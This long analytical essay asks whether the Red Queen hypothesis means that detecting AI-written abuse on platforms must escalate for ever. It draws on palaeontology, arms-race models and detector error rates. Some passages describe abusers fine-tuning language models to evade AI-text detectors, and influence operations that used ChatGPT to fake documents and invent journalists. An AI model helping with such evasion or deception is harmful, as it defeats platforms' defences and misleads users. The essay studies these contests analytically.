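# Does the Red Queen hypothesis imply endless escalation in detecting AI-written abuse on platforms?

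## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that a species must keep evolving merely to hold its place, because its rivals, predators and parasites keep evolving too. Biologists know the proposal as the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". Writers on technology have borrowed the idea for contests between people. One such contest sets online platforms against abusers: people or groups who post harmful AI-written content, such as scams, spam or covert propaganda. The platform builds a detector, abusers find a way round it, and the platform builds another. From this pattern it is easy to infer that the contest can only intensify. The inference has four premises and a conclusion:

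1. Abusers adapt to detectors.
2. Each adaptation worsens the platform's position.
3. The platform must respond or lose ground.
4. Nothing bounds this process.
5. Therefore detection must escalate for ever.

The idea of endless escalation between abusers and detectors predates chatbots. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a paper on email, described spammers and filters as in a perpetual "arms race", a term that Richard Dawkins and John Krebs had applied in 1979 to reciprocal adaptation and counter-adaptation between opponents in nature. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) describe how the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to submissions under a flood of AI-written stories and later reopened, saying that it could now distinguish them from human-written ones well enough. They add that nobody knows how long that will last.

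The usual argument for the first premise is that an abuser can fine-tune a language model (train it further on chosen examples) until its output passes a given detector, and can do so again when a new detector appears. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, report a common objection to AI-text detection, that this retraining leads to "an endless cycle between adversaries and detectors". They accept that the cycle exists but deny that it makes detection pointless. Researchers have competed with the makers of social media bots since 2010 without giving up, and Thorat and Caines consider it reasonable to aim for a detector that works for a considerable time while its makers look for weaknesses and retrain it. Fortune (2025) adds that detection tools must be public to be useful, and that this openness helps people evade them. This applies more to tools for teachers than to platforms, which can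 keep their detectors private, although abusers still learn something from seeing which of their posts are removed.

*Metis AI* (2026), which discusses AI-generated spam on a hobbyist forum, comes close to the second and third premises when it describes "a non-convergent arms race where every solution reshapes the problem". It draws on a 2018 review by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, who describe each defensive patch as redirecting attackers' effort without removing it. But redirected effort need not leave the platform worse off. For example, a scammer who drops the payment link to get past a filter also makes it harder for the victim to pay.

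The fourth premise has a mathematical version. One can treat human writing and AI writing as two probability distributions over possible texts. According to *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025), nothing prevents the AI distribution from coming arbitrarily close to the human one. A test that relies on a fixed gap between them becomes less reliable as the gap shrinks.

Showing that this escalation could happen doesn't show how often it does. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records on scholarly publishing, where authors use AI to write papers and reviewers use it to judge them. It counts something as an arms-race episode only if one party acts, another responds, and the response changes incentives, costs or capabilities in a way that can prompt further adaptation. The review found good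 evidence that authors can manipulate AI reviewers and that conferences and publishers have responded. Evidence that authors then adapted to the new rules was much weaker, and single studies rarely recorded a whole sequence. Scammers probably have stronger reasons to persist than academics do, so this finding may not apply to platforms. But the same standard applies, because evidence that someone could evade a detector doesn't show that abusers did, or that the platform then had to respond.

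### What might escalate

In the conclusion of the inference, "escalate" could refer to the methods the two sides use, what they spend, or the success rate, which is the share of attempts that get past the defence. Any one of these might have a stable endpoint, a state that neither side gains by leaving, while the others have none.

Suppose a scammer sends 10,000 messages a month through a platform and adopts a new disguise at the start of each month, such as a different script, a different pretext, or a misspelling that the filter was not trained on. Half of the first 400 messages get through. By then the platform's two analysts have retrained the filter, and it stops the other 9,600. The success rate for the month is 200 in 10,000, or 2%. If the scammer changes disguise and the analysts retrain the filter every month with the same result, the success rate is still 2% after ten years and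 120 disguises.

The methods in this story never stop changing, because the scammer always gains by replacing an old disguise with a new one. Spending and the success rate, however, levelled off in the first month. Half of all messages would get through if the analysts stopped retraining the filter, and none would if the scammer stopped changing disguises, so neither side has a reason to change its routine. An observer who counted only the disguises would report an endless race.

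If each new disguise in the story is instead a little harder to learn than the last, the platform needs a third analyst in the second year and a tenth by the end of the decade to keep the scammer's success rate at 2%. Spending then has no endpoint either, although users notice no difference. The success rate rises only if the extra analysts fail to keep up. Harm can also grow while the success rate stays flat. If AI lets the scammer send 100,000 messages a month for the price of 10,000, a constant 2% means 2,000 scams are delivered instead of 200.

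Carroll's image fits the first version of the story best, because the Red Queen runs and stays where she is. In *Synthetic Counteradaptation*, Frisch, Kay and Tomei (2025) apply Van Valen's hypothesis to AI fakes. They imagine a future in which governments require watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI output) in all published AI content, and hackers learn to erase the marks from fakes and forge them onto genuine footage. They suggest that such cycles may end in a continuous stalemate, "a dynamic equilibrium of the Red Queen running in place". They acknowledge that the scenario is speculative, but it starts from the same hypothesis as the five-line inference and ends in a standstill in results instead of escalation.

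### What a detector looks for

"Detection" covers at least three tasks. The first is origin detection, which means judging whether an AI or a person wrote a text. Thorat and Caines class it as a type of authorship attribution, the old problem of working out who wrote something. The second is judging whether a text is harmful, such as a scam or an incitement to violence, regardless of who wrote it. The third is examining the behaviour of the accounts that post it. *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how Reddit does this. The company checks for suspicious signals at sign-up, uses language models to find coordinated patterns among the accounts that get past that check, and asks for verification where an account looks automated.

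Whether AI wrote a post and whether the post is abusive are separate questions. Someone writing in a second language may use a chatbot to correct an honest post about a lost cat, and a scammer may write every word without AI. Some abuse can be detected only by comparing posts, as when one person controls a hundred accounts that each post a harmless sentence praising the same product.

Some platform rules depend on whether content was made by AI. Snapchat has stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, and Pinterest lets users limit how much AI-generated content they see (Hutchinson, *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, 2026). To enforce such rules, a platform has to know which content came from an AI. For scams and covert propaganda, AI origin is at most a clue to abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations,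 without mentioning AI, as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes by people who hide who they are or what they intend.

Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 show how much the tasks can differ. Antoniuk (2026) describes them in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Russian operatives used a fabricated identity to run a sham research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center. They hired local people who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been those employees' own research. The operatives used ChatGPT elsewhere, to fake leaked documents and script audio recordings, and at least some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed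 nearly 100 articles under those journalists' names in about a dozen outlets, using ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

A perfect origin detector would have caught the Iranian comments, which hardly anyone read, but it would have passed the research that employees carried out in good faith. A filter for harmful text would have found little to flag in that research either. The deception was about who was behind the institute and the bylines. OpenAI had evidence of this that a social media platform normally lacks, because it could see what the operators typed into ChatGPT and in which language. These are only the operations that OpenAI caught, so they may not be typical. OpenAI said they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making parts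 of the work easier.

This bears on the fourth premise. The argument that AI text can come ever closer to human text applies to origin detection, not to checking whether a message asks for the reader's bank details or whether forty accounts opened from one address in one afternoon. Abusers adapt to those checks too, and *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) describes a "vicious circle" in which early success at spotting automated accounts led bot makers to build more sophisticated ones. But claims about that circle need their own evidence, which a proof about the statistics of text can't provide.

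### Two kinds of error

Whatever its target, a detector misses some abusive posts and flags some legitimate ones. A true positive is an abusive post that it flags, and a false positive is a legitimate post that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate posts that are flagged.

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 posts, 1% of them abusive, and a detector that catches 95% of the abusive posts and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. The detector flags 9,500 of the 10,000 abusive posts and misses 500. It also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 legitimate posts, so slightly more than half of its 19,400 flags are wrong. Legitimate posts outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong flags. If 10% of the posts were abusive, the same detector would flag 95,000 posts correctly and 9,000 wrongly, and about 91% of its flags would be right.

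Detectors that do very well in laboratory tests can therefore disappoint in use. Thorat and Caines mention two origin detectors that caught at least 99% of AI-written texts on a standard benchmark, with a false positive rate of 5%. If 1% of a million posts were AI-written, those rates would produce about 9,900 correct flags and 49,500 wrong ones, so only one flag in six would be right. Several universities have declined to use Turnitin's AI detector because it produced too many false positives. On platforms, moderation errors can lead to users losing their accounts. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's automated moderation has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that the only way to appeal is often through more AI.

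The abusers' success rate has to be read alongside the false positive rate. In the worked example, the detector misses 500 of 10,000 abusive posts, so the abusers' success rate is 5%. The platform could cut that to zero by blocking every post, or lower it by flagging anything slightly suspicious. A falling success rate is therefore evidence of a better defence only if the false positive rate has not risen. A platform's defence can also get worse while the success rate holds steady, if the platform has to block more and more innocent people to keep it there.

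### The biology and how it maps onto platforms

The remaining terms come from evolutionary biology. Individuals in a population differ, and their offspring inherit some of the differences. Natural selection occurs when an inherited trait helps individuals survive and breed, so that they leave more descendants than others and the trait becomes more common over generations. An individual's fitness is roughly its expected number of offspring, and selection depends on fitness relative to others in the population. Coevolution is evolution in which two or more lineages repeatedly change the selection acting on each other.

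Frisch and colleagues give the example of parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in living caterpillars. Caterpillars whose immune systems could fight off the eggs survived to breed, and the defence spread. Wasps that happened to inject venom with their eggs then left more young, because the venom shuts down the caterpillar's immune system. The Red Queen hypothesis extends this to whole communities of species. *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a study that pits programs written by language models against one another, explains that under this hypothesis organisms must keep evolving "simply to maintain their relative fitness" in a changing environment.

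When the Red Queen hypothesis is applied to platforms, the abuser corresponds to the predator or parasite, and the platform and its users correspond to the prey or host. Fitness corresponds to profit for a scammer and reach for a propagandist. Both kinds of abuser exploit people's attention, which *"In vivo" spam filtering* had already identified as the resource spammers seek.

This match is an assumption, and it is inexact in several ways. Abusers study the filter and aim at its weak points rather than waiting for a lucky mutation, as Biggio and Roli stressed about attackers on machine-learning systems in general. They can also buy or copy a working trick within days, or revive one they abandoned years ago. That could make the contest faster than any in nature. Their ability to plan could also make the contest easier to stop, because they can see when an attack is no longer profitable and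 find other work.

The defending side also fits the biological model poorly. A caterpillar is one animal with an interest in staying alive, whereas a platform and its users are separate parties. When a scam succeeds, the user loses savings and the platform loses some goodwill, so the platform may reasonably decide that a certain amount of fraud is cheaper to tolerate than to prevent. Nor is there a large population of platforms like Facebook in which the poorly defended ones die early and the rest reproduce. A platform can also change the rules in ways that no host can, for instance by requiring new users to verify their identity before they post.

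Comparing abusers to predators has different implications from comparing them to parasites. A predator gains by killing its prey, but many parasites do better if the host stays alive. A spammer resembles these parasites in this respect, because driving everyone off a platform would leave nobody to spam. Biological evidence applies to platforms only as far as such comparisons hold, and they may hold for only some kinds of abusers.

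## The fossil record: what Van Valen found and inferred

The Red Queen hypothesis began as an explanation for a pattern in how long groups of organisms last. Palaeontologists estimate the lifespan of a species, genus or family from the oldest and youngest rocks that contain its fossils. For his 1973 paper, *A New Evolutionary Law*, Van Valen gathered these estimates for about 25,000 groups, from single-celled plankton to mammals, and plotted them as survivorship curves.

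A survivorship curve for the families of clams, for example, shows how many would still be alive at each age if they had all originated at the same moment. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a fall from 1,000 to 500 covers the same distance as a fall from 100 to 50. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* (Žliobaitė, 2024) explains how to read the result. The risk of extinction rises with age if the line steepens, falls if it flattens, and stays the same if it is straight. Deaths of individual animals rarely follow a straight line, but radioactive decay and the lengths of phone calls do.

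Most of Van Valen's lines were nearly straight. This is the law of constant extinction: within a group of ecologically similar organisms, the chance that a lineage dies out in the next million years does not depend on how long it has already existed. If N0 species start together, the number left after time t is

N(t) = N0·e^(−δt)

where δ is the extinction rate. The half-life, the time in which half the species disappear, is ln 2/δ.

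If a group starts with 1,000 species and δ is 0.0693 per million years, the half-life is 0.693/0.0693, or 10 million years. That leaves 500 species after 10 million years, 250 after 20 million and 125 after 30 million. Each of those last 125 still has a 6.7% chance of dying out in the next million years, the same as at the start. The average lifespan is 1/δ, about 14.4 million years, which exceeds the half-life because a few species last a very long time.

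In Van Valen's law, the extinction rate δ is constant only in the sense that it does not depend on a lineage's age. The rate differs between groups. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis*, Occam's Typewriter's close reading of the 1973 paper, mentions that early trilobites died out about twice as fast as late ones. According to *Decline in extinction rates*, the average rate in the fossil record also appears to have fallen over the Phanerozoic, roughly the last 540 million years.

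Families that are still alive are hard to plot because nobody knows how much longer they will last. In *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979), Van Valen showed that the obvious corrections are biased. Doubling the age of each living family, on the reasoning that the present cuts a lifespan in half on average, overestimates the total lifespan. He also showed that mixing two groups with different extinction rates bends the line, because the short-lived members die out early and the tail consists mostly of long-lived ones. In his simulations, the bend was hard to see when two equally numerous groups had rates that differed by less than a factor of about three, so a line that looks straight can hide considerable variation in extinction rates.

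Van Valen conceded that errors in the data alone would keep the lines from being perfectly straight. He considered formal tests of straightness futile because nobody could say exactly what shape those errors should produce. This makes the law harder to refute than it appears from its equation.

### From constant extinction to the Red Queen

The pattern is surprising because natural selection should make a lineage better adapted over time. If its surroundings stayed the same, an old lineage ought to be safer from extinction than a young one. Van Valen inferred that the "effective environment" of a group "deteriorates at a stochastic constant rate". The effective environment is everything that affects the members' survival, including other species, and the rate at which it gets worse varies randomly around a steady average.

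Extinction rates also differed between adaptive zones, which are roughly different ways of life. Extinction was therefore random with respect to age but not ecology, so Van Valen looked for a cause within each zone and concluded that it was the other species. *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* (1980) illustrated the idea with a forest. Light that one plant absorbs is no longer available to any other, and the carbon that plants fix can be burned only once, whether by animals, fungi or microbes. Van Valen wrote, "What one species or individual gains, the rest lose." He defined the Red Queen hypothesis as the claim that a rise in the food energy one species controls is balanced by an equal total fall among the species it interacts with.

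Under this assumption, when one species improves, its neighbours lose a little. Most of them adapt and recover, but their recovery takes something from others. Every species keeps improving, but none becomes safer for long because its rivals improve too. At any moment some species are failing to keep up, and these may be old or young.

The claim is about extinction risk across the many species of an adaptive zone. Van Valen used predators and prey, and hosts and parasites, to illustrate how one species' gain can hurt another, but he warned that evolution is "ordinarily irreducible to a two-person game". A species' most important adversary may change, and many species may never have a single main one. A species of deer might lose ground to a tick in one period and to a rival grazer in another without ever becoming faster. Van Valen also remarked that "the best strategy may be not to evolve".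 The hypothesis does not require any particular pair of opponents to keep escalating.

Van Valen called the zero-sum constraint a realistic idealisation and listed exceptions to it, including mass extinctions and the first colonisation of the land. In the discussion printed with the 1980 paper, Anatol Rapoport objected that organisms use only a tiny part of the sunlight reaching the Earth, so they could in principle cooperate to capture more. Van Valen replied that pigments can absorb only certain light, that water and other resources run short, and that organisms would already capture more if they could. Chris Plowright rejected the zero-sum hypothesis and pointed out that watering a desert greatly increases the energy that life captures there.

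### Maynard Smith's objection

The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith had raised a different problem in 1976. He argued that even if species do worsen one another's surroundings, a constant extinction rate follows only if the gains and losses balance exactly. He measured how well a species was doing by its lag, the distance between its present form and the form best suited to its surroundings. When a species evolves, its own lag shrinks and its neighbours' lags grow.

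A simplified calculation shows why the exact balance matters. Suppose each unit of improvement in one species adds a total of k units of lag to the others, which then evolve until they have removed it. After n rounds, the change per round is k^n times its initial value. If k is exactly 1, evolution continues at the same pace forever. If k is 0.9, the pace after 20 rounds is 12% of the original, and evolution dies away unless something from outside disturbs it. If k is 1.1, the pace after 20 rounds is 6.7 times the original and still rising. The zero-sum assumption sets k at 1, so the steady Red Queen lies on the boundary between evolution that dies away and evolution that keeps accelerating. Maynard Smith later developed a full model of this question with Nils Stenseth.

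An approximate balance can still sustain a long contest. With k at 0.99, the pace after 100 rounds is 37% of the original. In the discussion of Van Valen's 1980 paper, Maynard Smith thought it not unreasonable to infer a constant extinction rate from an energy supply that was constant to within a factor of two, given a steady pattern of common and rare species. His remaining objection was that Van Valen called control of energy "fitness", a word with a different technical meaning.

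The argument for endless escalation on platforms also depends on the size of k. Its second premise is that each adaptation by abusers worsens the platform's position by an unspecified amount. If a scammer's new disguise gets only a few more messages through, and the platform responds with a small change to a filter, the next round may be smaller still.

### Fossil tests since 1973

Žliobaitė tested the law on mammal species, whereas earlier tests had used genera or families. Her curves for the six largest orders, which include rodents, carnivores and primates, were convincingly straight. A few of the smaller orders did not fit, and neither did the hominins, the human branch of the primates. Hominin species seemed to face a higher risk of extinction as they aged, though this may only reflect researchers' habit of splitting human fossils into too many species.

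In *The Red Queen Revisited*, however, Finnegan, Payne and Wang (2008) found that in most intervals of the marine fossil record, older genera were less likely to die out than younger ones. The effect persisted when they controlled for the number of species in a genus and the size of its geographic range. Both tend to be greater in older genera, and either would protect a genus even if each species faced a constant risk. Saulsbury, Parins-Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Age-Dependent Extinction and the Neutral Theory of Biodiversity*, concluded that extinction risk declines with age at least as often as it stays constant. In December 2025, Nautilus reported that researchers at the University of Zurich had refuted Van Valen's law for sharks and rays, using 20,000 fossils from the past 145 million years.

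Timing may matter as well. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found that older insect lineages died out more readily during the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago, but found no effect of age before or after it. The evidence that age had no effect outside the crisis is weak, however. The study estimated a number that equals 1 when extinction risk is independent of age, and its plausible values for the period before the crisis ranged from 0.6 to 4.7, which includes a strong age effect.

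Old genera could survive better than young ones without gaining on their rivals, so such a pattern would not necessarily contradict the Red Queen. *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on a model in which each marine genus receives a fixed toughness when it originates. At each extinction event, every genus also receives a random amount of luck, and the model removes as many genera as actually died, starting with those that have the lowest combination of toughness and luck. Fragile genera disappear early, so the old ones that remain are mostly tough, even though no genus's toughness changes. With one adjustable number, the weight of luck, the model accounted for 64% of the variation in survival across 84 events. Letting toughness grow or shrink with age barely improved the fit.

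Van Valen had predicted this bend for mixed groups. He had restricted his law to ecologically similar organisms, and the marine genera taken together are not ecologically similar. The marine data therefore count against a constant risk of extinction as a rule for all life, but they do not show that lineages become less likely to go extinct as they age.

A straight line would not prove the Red Queen hypothesis either. The neutral theory that Saulsbury and colleagues apply to fossils assumes that species are ecologically interchangeable and that chance births and deaths determine which survive. It predicts a higher extinction risk among young species. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, replied that the Red Queen hypothesis is also compatible with that pattern, for instance because young species often have small ranges. Johnson also built a model in which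 species do not compete, and produced various relationships between age and extinction by changing population limits and the strength of random shocks. If models with and without competition can both fit the curves, the curves alone cannot identify the cause.

Palaeontologists have therefore looked for other evidence of what drives extinction. The main alternative to the Red Queen is the Court Jester hypothesis, named by Anthony Barnosky in 2001, which attributes most evolution and extinction to unpredictable changes in the physical environment, such as climate shifts or the movement of continents. In 2013 Tiago Quental and Charles Marshall examined 19 groups of land mammals from the past 66 million years. The groups declined as much because new species stopped appearing as because existing ones died out faster. Quental and Marshall interpreted this as a failure to keep pace with a deteriorating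 environment, and so as support for the Red Queen. The result fits the Red Queen hypothesis better than it fits sudden catastrophes, but slow climate change could also make an environment deteriorate.

Many researchers had expected rivals and parasites to dominate over short periods and physical change to dominate over long ones. *Decoupling speciation and extinction reveals both abiotic and biotic drivers*, a study of 250 million years of crocodiles and their extinct relatives, found that neither dominated. Their relative importance depended on how the animals lived. The study also cites other work that found effects of rivals over more than 40 million years.

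### Vermeij and Roopnarine's case against the Red Queen

Vermeij and Roopnarine make the most thorough case against the hypothesis in *Reining in the Red Queen* (2013). They agree that organisms exert strong selection on one another, but reject three assumptions they find in the hypothesis: that adaptation is continuous, that organisms are important agents of extinction, and that evolution divides a fixed stock of resources.

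Vermeij and Roopnarine cite fossil species that kept the same form for tens of thousands to millions of years as evidence against continuous adaptation. They suggest that most organisms are good enough for a wide range of conditions and don't need to be the best possible. Hermit crabs, for example, usually live in shells so small that they produce fewer young than they could. Many organisms also meet a new threat without evolving, by learning, changing their behaviour or growing a defence only when an enemy is near. Trade-offs limit further improvement, since energy used for armour can't go to growth or breeding. Vermeij and Roopnarine expect large improvements to come in bursts, when warming or some other outside event makes more energy available.

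Vermeij and Roopnarine's case against organisms as agents of extinction rests largely on refuges. A new predator or competitor may drive a species out of its best habitat, but the species usually survives somewhere the enemy is absent or ineffective. Most convincing examples of one species exterminating another come from islands and lakes, which have few refuges. Species introduced to continents or oceans rarely wipe out native ones. Humans have exterminated many species, but Vermeij and Roopnarine regard this as a product of technology with no earlier parallel.

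On the fixed stock of resources, they cite evidence that phosphate, a nutrient that limits life in the sea, became almost seven times as concentrated between the earlier and the later part of the Phanerozoic. Land plants and their fungi added to the supply of nutrients by speeding up the chemical weathering of rock a hundredfold, which released minerals, and burrowing animals brought buried nutrients back to the surface. When resources grow in this way, even competitors can improve at the same time.

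These arguments also apply to a 2011 review in which Lee Hsiang Liow, Van Valen and Stenseth extended the Red Queen from populations to larger groups and whole communities. The review linked extinction to how full a community is, but Vermeij and Roopnarine answer that when a barrier falls and two long-separated faunas mix, both usually end up with more species than before, which suggests that neither was full.

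#### The three-species game

Vermeij and Roopnarine devised a game with three species, A, B and C, to show how rarely interactions produce endless change in one direction. Each species has one trait, which can rise or fall, and each species affects both others. A positive effect changes the other species' trait in the same direction, and a negative effect changes it in the opposite direction. Each of the six effects can have either sign, so there are 2^6 = 64 possible games. Every game begins with a one-unit rise in A's trait, and then all three species respond simultaneously at each step.

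If all six effects among the three species are positive, a rise in A's trait raises B's and C's, which raise A's again, and all three traits increase forever. If one effect is reversed, so that a rise in B lowers C, then B and C still rise after A does. At the next step, A and B rise while C falls. After that, the effects on each species cancel and the traits stop changing.

Vermeij and Roopnarine found that in three of 64 games, all three traits keep changing in one direction forever. In eight others, B and C do so while A stays constant. In the remaining 53, every trait either moves back and forth or stops changing. They conclude that fewer than 5% of three-species interactions would be consistent with the Red Queen.

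The count of three seems to be one too low. In their game 45, A and C push each other the same way and both oppose B. Game 23 is identical except that B and C have swapped places, so it must have the same outcome, and working through the rules confirms that all three traits keep changing in one direction forever. The published table lists game 23 as moving back and forth. The correct share would then be 4 in 64, or 6.25%, which hardly changes the argument.

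The game shows that mutual influence is not enough to produce endless one-way change, because conflicting pressures can cancel, but it cannot show how common such change is in nature. The 5% figure treats all 64 combinations as equally likely, and real communities may contain some far more often than others. The game also gives every effect the same strength and leaves out population sizes, the drawbacks of a trait and the limits on it. Drawbacks and limits would stop some of the contests that run for ever in the game, while unequal strengths would prevent some of the exact cancellations that stop others.

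Under the same rules with only two species, there are four possible games. In two of them, each trait keeps moving in one direction forever, and in the other two, both traits move back and forth. One of the one-way games is the classic arms race, in which predators and prey keep driving each other to become faster. Endless one-way change is rare in the three-species game because the third species' influence often offsets that of the others.

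#### The defence

In *Running with the Red Queen*, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) explain the case for the hypothesis by contrasting adaptation to physical surroundings with adaptation to other species. Physical surroundings commonly change slowly, so adaptation to them should slow down as a species approaches its best form, but enemies and rivals evolve in response, so the best form keeps changing. Žliobaitė adds a reason why species should not become safer from extinction as they get older. However well adapted a species is, a close relative or even one of its own descendants can share all its advantages and be slightly better suited to present conditions.

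In his 1980 paper, Van Valen also answered part of the criticism about resources in advance. He treated the colonisation of land and similar events as interruptions that set a new level of available energy, after which the zero-sum contest resumes. An energy supply that rises in steps over hundreds of millions of years could still be nearly constant over the few million years that a typical species lasts. This reply does not address long periods of stasis or refuges, and the critics have the stronger argument on both. If most species change little for most of their existence, continuous evolutionary change cannot be what keeps them alive.

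### What fossils can say about two opponents

Vermeij and Roopnarine think Red Queen dynamics can occur only in a narrow range of cases, including the one most like a platform and its abusers. They accept that these dynamics can occur for a short time when two species, such as a host and its parasite, adapt specifically to each other, but they expect even these contests to reach constraints quickly and stop. Fossils are little help in checking this, because a host and a parasite can pass through thousands of generations in the time between two layers of rock, and immune defences seldom leave a trace.

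Survivorship curves also show when things ended but not why, and this would be equally true of curves drawn from platform data. Suppose that 10% of the scam campaigns on a platform end each week, whatever their age, so that 48 out of 100 survive for seven weeks. The platform might be constantly improving its filters to catch up with ever better disguises. It might instead be inspecting a random tenth of all campaigns each week, by a method that has not changed in years. Or the scammers might be giving up at that rate for reasons of their own. All three would produce the same straight line, so the line could not show whether either side had changed its methods or spending.

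The long periods of stasis are more informative. Fossil species have lived among evolving predators and competitors, sometimes for millions of years, with little visible change in shape, so adapting enemies do not by themselves force a species to keep changing its form. Some of these species may still have been evolving in ways that shells and bones do not preserve. Determining whether two opponents are escalating requires measuring the traits of both over many generations.

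## Mathematical models: when evolutionary arms races stop, cycle or continue

With a mathematical model, researchers can follow both opponents for as many generations as they like. Much of this modelling builds on an informal argument that Dawkins and Krebs made in 1979 in *Arms races between and within species*. They argued that when two lineages, such as foxes and rabbits, keep adapting to each other, the result may be "an unstable runaway escalation", which they called an arms race.

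Dawkins and Krebs distinguished symmetric from asymmetric arms races. In a symmetric race both sides compete by the same means, as when stags evolve larger antlers to fight other stags. In an asymmetric race the sides have different tasks, such as attack and defence. Either kind can occur between species or within one. Cuckoos and the birds that raise their chicks are in an asymmetric race between species. Queen and worker ants are in an asymmetric race within a species, over how the colony divides its investment among its young. Dawkins and Krebs doubted that symmetric races between species matter much, because competitors tend to diverge. Two birds that eat the same seeds may come to prefer different seeds instead of evolving ever larger beaks. Platforms and abusers are in an asymmetric race, since abusers try to get posts through and platforms try to block them.

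The 1979 paper did take runaway escalation seriously. In its conclusion, which *This Week's Citation Classic* (2008) quotes, Dawkins and Krebs suggested that an arms race "might eventually hasten extinction of the lineage". But they also listed four ways in which a race can end:

- One lineage drives the other extinct.
- One lineage reaches its optimum, which prevents the other from reaching its own.
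- Both lineages reach a mutual local optimum, where a small change would leave either of them worse off. Their example was flowers and bees.
- The race has no stable end and cycles continuously.

Of the outcomes Dawkins and Krebs list, extinction and either kind of optimum end the race. A cycle continues, but the same traits recur and none grows without limit. They do not list endless escalation, so a writer who cites the paper for it leaves out how they thought arms races end. They also declined to claim that most evolutionary change comes from arms races.

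### Whether there is a peak to reach

The four endings came without a formula for predicting which one would occur. In 1984 Stenseth and Maynard Smith looked for the conditions under which evolution continues forever and those under which it stops. They used lag load, a measure Maynard Smith had introduced in 1976. Vermeij and Roopnarine explain lag load with an adaptive landscape, an imaginary map on which each location is a possible form of a species and height is that form's fitness. Natural selection moves a species uphill, and its lag load is the distance left to the peak.

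A species with a large lag load, meaning it is far from its fitness peak, evolves quickly and slows down as it nears the peak, unless its neighbours' evolution keeps moving the peak away. Stenseth and Maynard Smith showed that both perpetual change and stasis were possible. But they could not translate the conditions for each into ecological terms, as Stenseth later acknowledged in *Coupled Fast and Slow Feedbacks Lead to Continual Evolution* (Wortel, Peters and Stenseth, 2019). A biologist studying a particular lake could not have used their result to predict whether its fish would keep evolving.

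Their model put each peak at an extreme of the trait, so a species could always approach it but never reach it. In *Red Queens and ESS* (1987), Rosenzweig, Brown and Vincent examined what happens when species can reach the peak. They first corrected the lag-load model, which had allowed a species to become infinitely badly adapted. The corrected model could produce a steady Red Queen. They then abandoned lag load as a measure of the rate of evolution, because very different animals can have the same load. For example, a slow rabbit with sharp hearing and a fast rabbit that is nearly deaf might be equally far from the best possible rabbit.

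Their own model followed the traits directly. Each trait changed at a rate proportional to the steepness of the landscape, and they simulated two or three species with up to five traits evolving at once. Traits that had no limit and worked best at their most extreme kept changing forever. Traits that had a limit, or that could improve only at the expense of other traits, stopped changing at an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which no rare alternative can outcompete once the whole population has adopted it. When a species had both kinds of trait, only the unlimited ones kept escalating.

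Unlimited traits may not exist in nature, so Rosenzweig and colleagues concluded that "the Red Queen may have no domain". They expected long periods of stasis, with a burst of change whenever a lineage broke out of an old compromise between traits. Natural selection still acts on a species that has reached a peak, but it now removes departures from the existing form. On platforms, this corresponds to a stable endpoint in methods. The scammer who drops the payment link to get past a filter faces a similar compromise between traits.

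A limit guarantees that escalation eventually ends, but the limit may be so far off that the race outlasts everyone involved in it. For example, if the legs of rabbits and foxes could double in length before becoming too fragile, the two species might escalate for a million years before they reached that limit.

The ecologist Peter Abrams made a different objection in a 1986 paper subtitled *the failure of the arms-race analogy*. The analogy assumes positive feedback, in which an improvement on one side leads to an improvement on the other. According to *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024), Abrams argued that the feedback between predators and prey can take other forms. For example, better defences may let more prey survive, so that predators meet prey more often.

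An adaptation can leave the opponent no worse off if the adapting population also grows, contrary to the second premise of the argument for endless escalation. Suppose a fox chases 10 rabbits a week and catches one in five, so it eats two. The rabbits become faster and the fox catches only one in ten, but the surviving rabbits breed until there are twice as many. The fox then chases 20 a week and still eats two, so faster rabbits need not lead to faster foxes.

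### Exceeding an opponent or matching it

In the examples so far, the side with more of something wins, but many contests work differently. *Running with the Red Queen* separates three modes of coevolution partly by what decides an encounter.

In escalatory dynamics, the outcome depends on the difference between two traits on a single scale, such as the speed of a predator and the speed of its prey. Each side gains by exceeding the other, so selection pushes both traits upward. These traits usually depend on many genes, so they can change gradually. The race may still reach an equilibrium or drive one species extinct. If extreme traits reduce fitness enough, escalation may also give way to de-escalation, after which the race can begin again.

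In fluctuating dynamics, the attacker has to match the victim, and a few genes determine whether it does. Parasites, for example, adapt to the most common type of host. Rare types escape, leave more offspring and become common, and the parasites adapt to them after a delay. Types rise and fall in turn, but today's hosts are, on average, no harder to infect than those of a hundred generations ago.

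Chase dynamics also depend on matching, but the traits are more complex and can vary in many directions. The victim evolves a new form that the attacker matches less closely, and the attacker evolves to restore the match. This keeps producing new types, whereas fluctuating dynamics reuse existing ones.

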